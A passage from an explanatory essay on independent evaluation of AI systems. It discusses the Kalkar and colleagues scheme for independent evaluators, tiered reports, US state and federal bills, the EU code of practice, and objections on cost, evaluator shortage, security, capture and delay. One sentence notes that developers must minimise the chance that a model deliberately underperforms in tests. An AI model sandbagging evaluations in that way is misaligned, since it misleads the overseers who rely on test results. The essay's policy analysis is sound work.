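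**"Insufficient evidence".** When records are missing, an evaluator can't prove that the chatbot is dangerous. If it has to choose between "pass" and "fail", the developer may present the lack of proof as a pass. Kalkar and colleagues would let an IVO report that the evidence is insufficient, and explain what it couldn't assess and why. They mention Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for an automated system and failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely data.

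This third result removes the most obvious reward for withholding information. It works best if somebody requires a pass, such as a bank that won't buy the chatbot without one. Otherwise a developer with something to hide might prefer "insufficient evidence" to a detailed account of the chatbot's failures.

**The reports.** The company would have a chance to fix problems or dispute the findings, and the IVO would test the fixes. A panel of other IVOs would examine technical disputes, and any disagreement that remained would stay in the record. Different readers would then get different versions:

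- The company and the oversight body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to take corrective action.
- Anyone settling a dispute would get the parts that concern it.
- A business that uses the developer's model would learn how it performs in that business, but not the developer's trade secrets.
- Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous findings from many evaluations.
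- The public would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations.

Tiers are a sensible way to keep the details of a working attack secret without hiding that it exists. But for the chatbot, the public statement could read "passed, with limitations" while the 20% figure appeared only in the full report. A rule that the statement must include the main results and the number of tries would prevent this at little risk to security.

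### Whom should the evaluations serve?

Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans confuse the company being evaluated with the people who need the results. Most evaluations focus on a handful of developers and on catastrophic risks. Their scheme would also serve businesses and public bodies that use AI, and help communities better understand systems that affect them. It would assess, for example, whether a system is reliable, whether disabled people can use it, and who receives its benefits and bears its burdens.

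An IVO's finding would therefore apply to one version of a system in a particular setting. For example, if a company built a school tutor on a developer's model, the evaluators would need to know about education as well as AI, and schools, teachers and parents would receive results suited to their decisions. A pass for the tutor would not apply to the same model in a bank's app. Such findings would be more informative than a general safety certificate, but also more expensive, because each significant use might need its own test.

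The scheme does less for affected groups when it assigns roles. Its list of participants gives the companies a part at every stage, while communities and the public come in only after the evaluation, to read the public statement and the anonymous trends. Kalkar and colleagues say that some teams may need people with local knowledge of an affected community, and they cite a framework in which disabled people join red teams. The fund would also consider an IVO's experience with affected groups when choosing among bids. But the pensioners' association would have no right to propose a question or comment on the plan.

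That is a strange omission in a scheme meant to serve more than the developers. The association could learn that the chatbot had passed a test of single messages, which it would have called the wrong test if consulted. The fund could publish draft plans for comment before it chose a bid, as the Health Effects Institute did for its reanalysis of the air-pollution studies. It could usually include the question and the threshold, even though some fraud scenarios would have to stay secret.

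### What the laws require

Only three of the six American measures below would make evaluation compulsory for some developers, and just one of those three is already law. The table is based on an October 2026 overview by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Who must undergo evaluation? | What must evaluators show? | Which risks does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Nobody | Expertise, independence and documented methods, to earn a state designation | Safety and risk in general |
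| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Nobody | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Not specified |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large developers of the most advanced models, every year from 2028 | Competence and financial independence from those developers | Catastrophic |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | Nobody, because the pilot is voluntary | Expertise; the state can approve up to five IVOs | Set by the state |
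| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Developers of the most advanced models, twice a year | A licence from a federal AI standards centre | Catastrophic |
| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress) | Very large developers, twice a year | A licence from the Commerce Department | Catastrophic |

Illinois has the strongest enacted law for protecting outside judgement because it requires developers to undergo an audit and requires the auditor to be financially independent. Its effect will depend on what "financially independent" means. If the term only bars an auditor from owning shares in the developer, the developer could still choose an auditor that hopes for next year's contract. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive even though they were separate firms from the companies they audited.

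California's SB 813 is instead meant to help customers, such as banks and schools, find a credible evaluator through state designation. Customers might then start to demand one, but the developer of the invented chatbot could ignore the scheme.

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. That may attract companies, but it also gives people outside the process more to lose. If a pensioner sued over a fraud, the company might be able to cite a favourable evaluation that she had no part in designing. The state could reduce this problem by consulting groups that represent people like her when it sets the risk standards.

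The federal draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would address the Forum's concern about retaliation, but it would also protect careless evaluators. The draft would also override some state AI laws. The chatbot's fraud problem would probably fall outside both federal proposals and the Illinois law, since stolen savings are unlikely to count as a catastrophe.

The overview doesn't specify who would pay under any of these measures, and it lists no role for affected groups. A developer that must undergo an audit will presumably have to pay for it, as Gujarat's plants did, unless the detailed rules create a fund.

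The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Apollo Research (2026), developers who follow it must test for the most serious risks with high scientific rigour, minimise the chance that a model deliberately underperforms in those tests, and leave a safety margin when they decide what risk is acceptable. For the chatbot, a margin might mean that a measured failure rate of 4% is too close to a limit of 5%.

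Under the code, developers should also bring in qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or they search and can't find anyone suitable. The developer still chooses and pays the evaluators, because the code creates no shared fund and gives affected groups no vote. The code is more specific about the quality of testing than the American measures are, but it does less than the Illinois law to make outside evaluation unavoidable.

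### Costs and objections

Money is probably the easiest problem to solve. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that Gujarat's reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mainly from cleaner water and air. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, where a serious test costs far more and the value of an avoided harm is harder to estimate. But large developers can afford it, given what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend. A flat fee would be hard on small companies, which is a good reason for the sliding scale.

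**There are too few evaluators.** The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few outside organisations could assess advanced models rigorously and securely. The developers behind that statement benefit from it, but Kalkar and colleagues also describe the pool as small, and say it overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. By contrast, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and they offered to do more work than the trial needed. If only three organisations could test a model's knowledge of biology, and one had a conflict of interest, drawing lots between the other two would achieve little, though fixed pay and repeat tests could still help.

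Rules about conflicts of interest can make the shortage worse. Apollo Research excludes staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. This is clearly right, but many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest training, professional certificates, and joint bids by several specialist organisations. These will take years, so it makes sense that Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028.

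Better rules also can't compensate for bad methods, because even an honest evaluator will report misleading results if the test is poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results generalize beyond the settings in which evaluators tested the model. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that testing gets less accurate as systems become more complex. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have IVOs disclose when no reliable method exists, and introduce stricter requirements as methods improve.

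Security is a reason to limit access, but not to let the developer alone set the limits. An oversight body could vet evaluators, restrict what they copy, and withdraw an IVO's designation if it mishandled secrets. GovAI argues that evaluators working inside the company can have deeper access under stronger security controls. Security conflicts somewhat with rotating evaluators, because each new team adds people who know how the model and its safeguards work. A six-person team replaced every year would expose the secrets to 30 people over five years.

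**A central body could come under the influence of the industry it oversees.** Influence over the fund could affect every evaluator's reports, whereas a developer that wins over one evaluator affects only that evaluator's. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude companies and IVOs from the fund's governance, publish an annual audit of its accounts, and have a public body approve its budget. They would also allow a non-governmental oversight body, which might be safer from changes of government. But someone still has to choose its members, and the most knowledgeable candidates will often be friends or former colleagues of the people they would oversee.

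Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks could eventually start colluding with the auditors. The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, which may be too short for collusion to develop. Rotating the back-checkers would help, if there are enough of them.

**Delay is the strongest practical objection** to the full scheme. If bidding takes ten working days, an access dispute five, the tests 20 and the company's response ten, the process takes nine weeks even if every stage finishes on time. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so the evaluators could still be writing about one model when its successor comes out.

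Annual audits avoid holding up each release, but about five of every six models would appear between audits. They suit a company's procedures better than a particular model. For individual models, the fund could assign an evaluator for a year or two and settle its access before the first model arrived. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time. The evaluator would get to know the developer's staff better, which has its own risks, but the developer couldn't dismiss it, and it couldn't count on being assigned to the same developer again.
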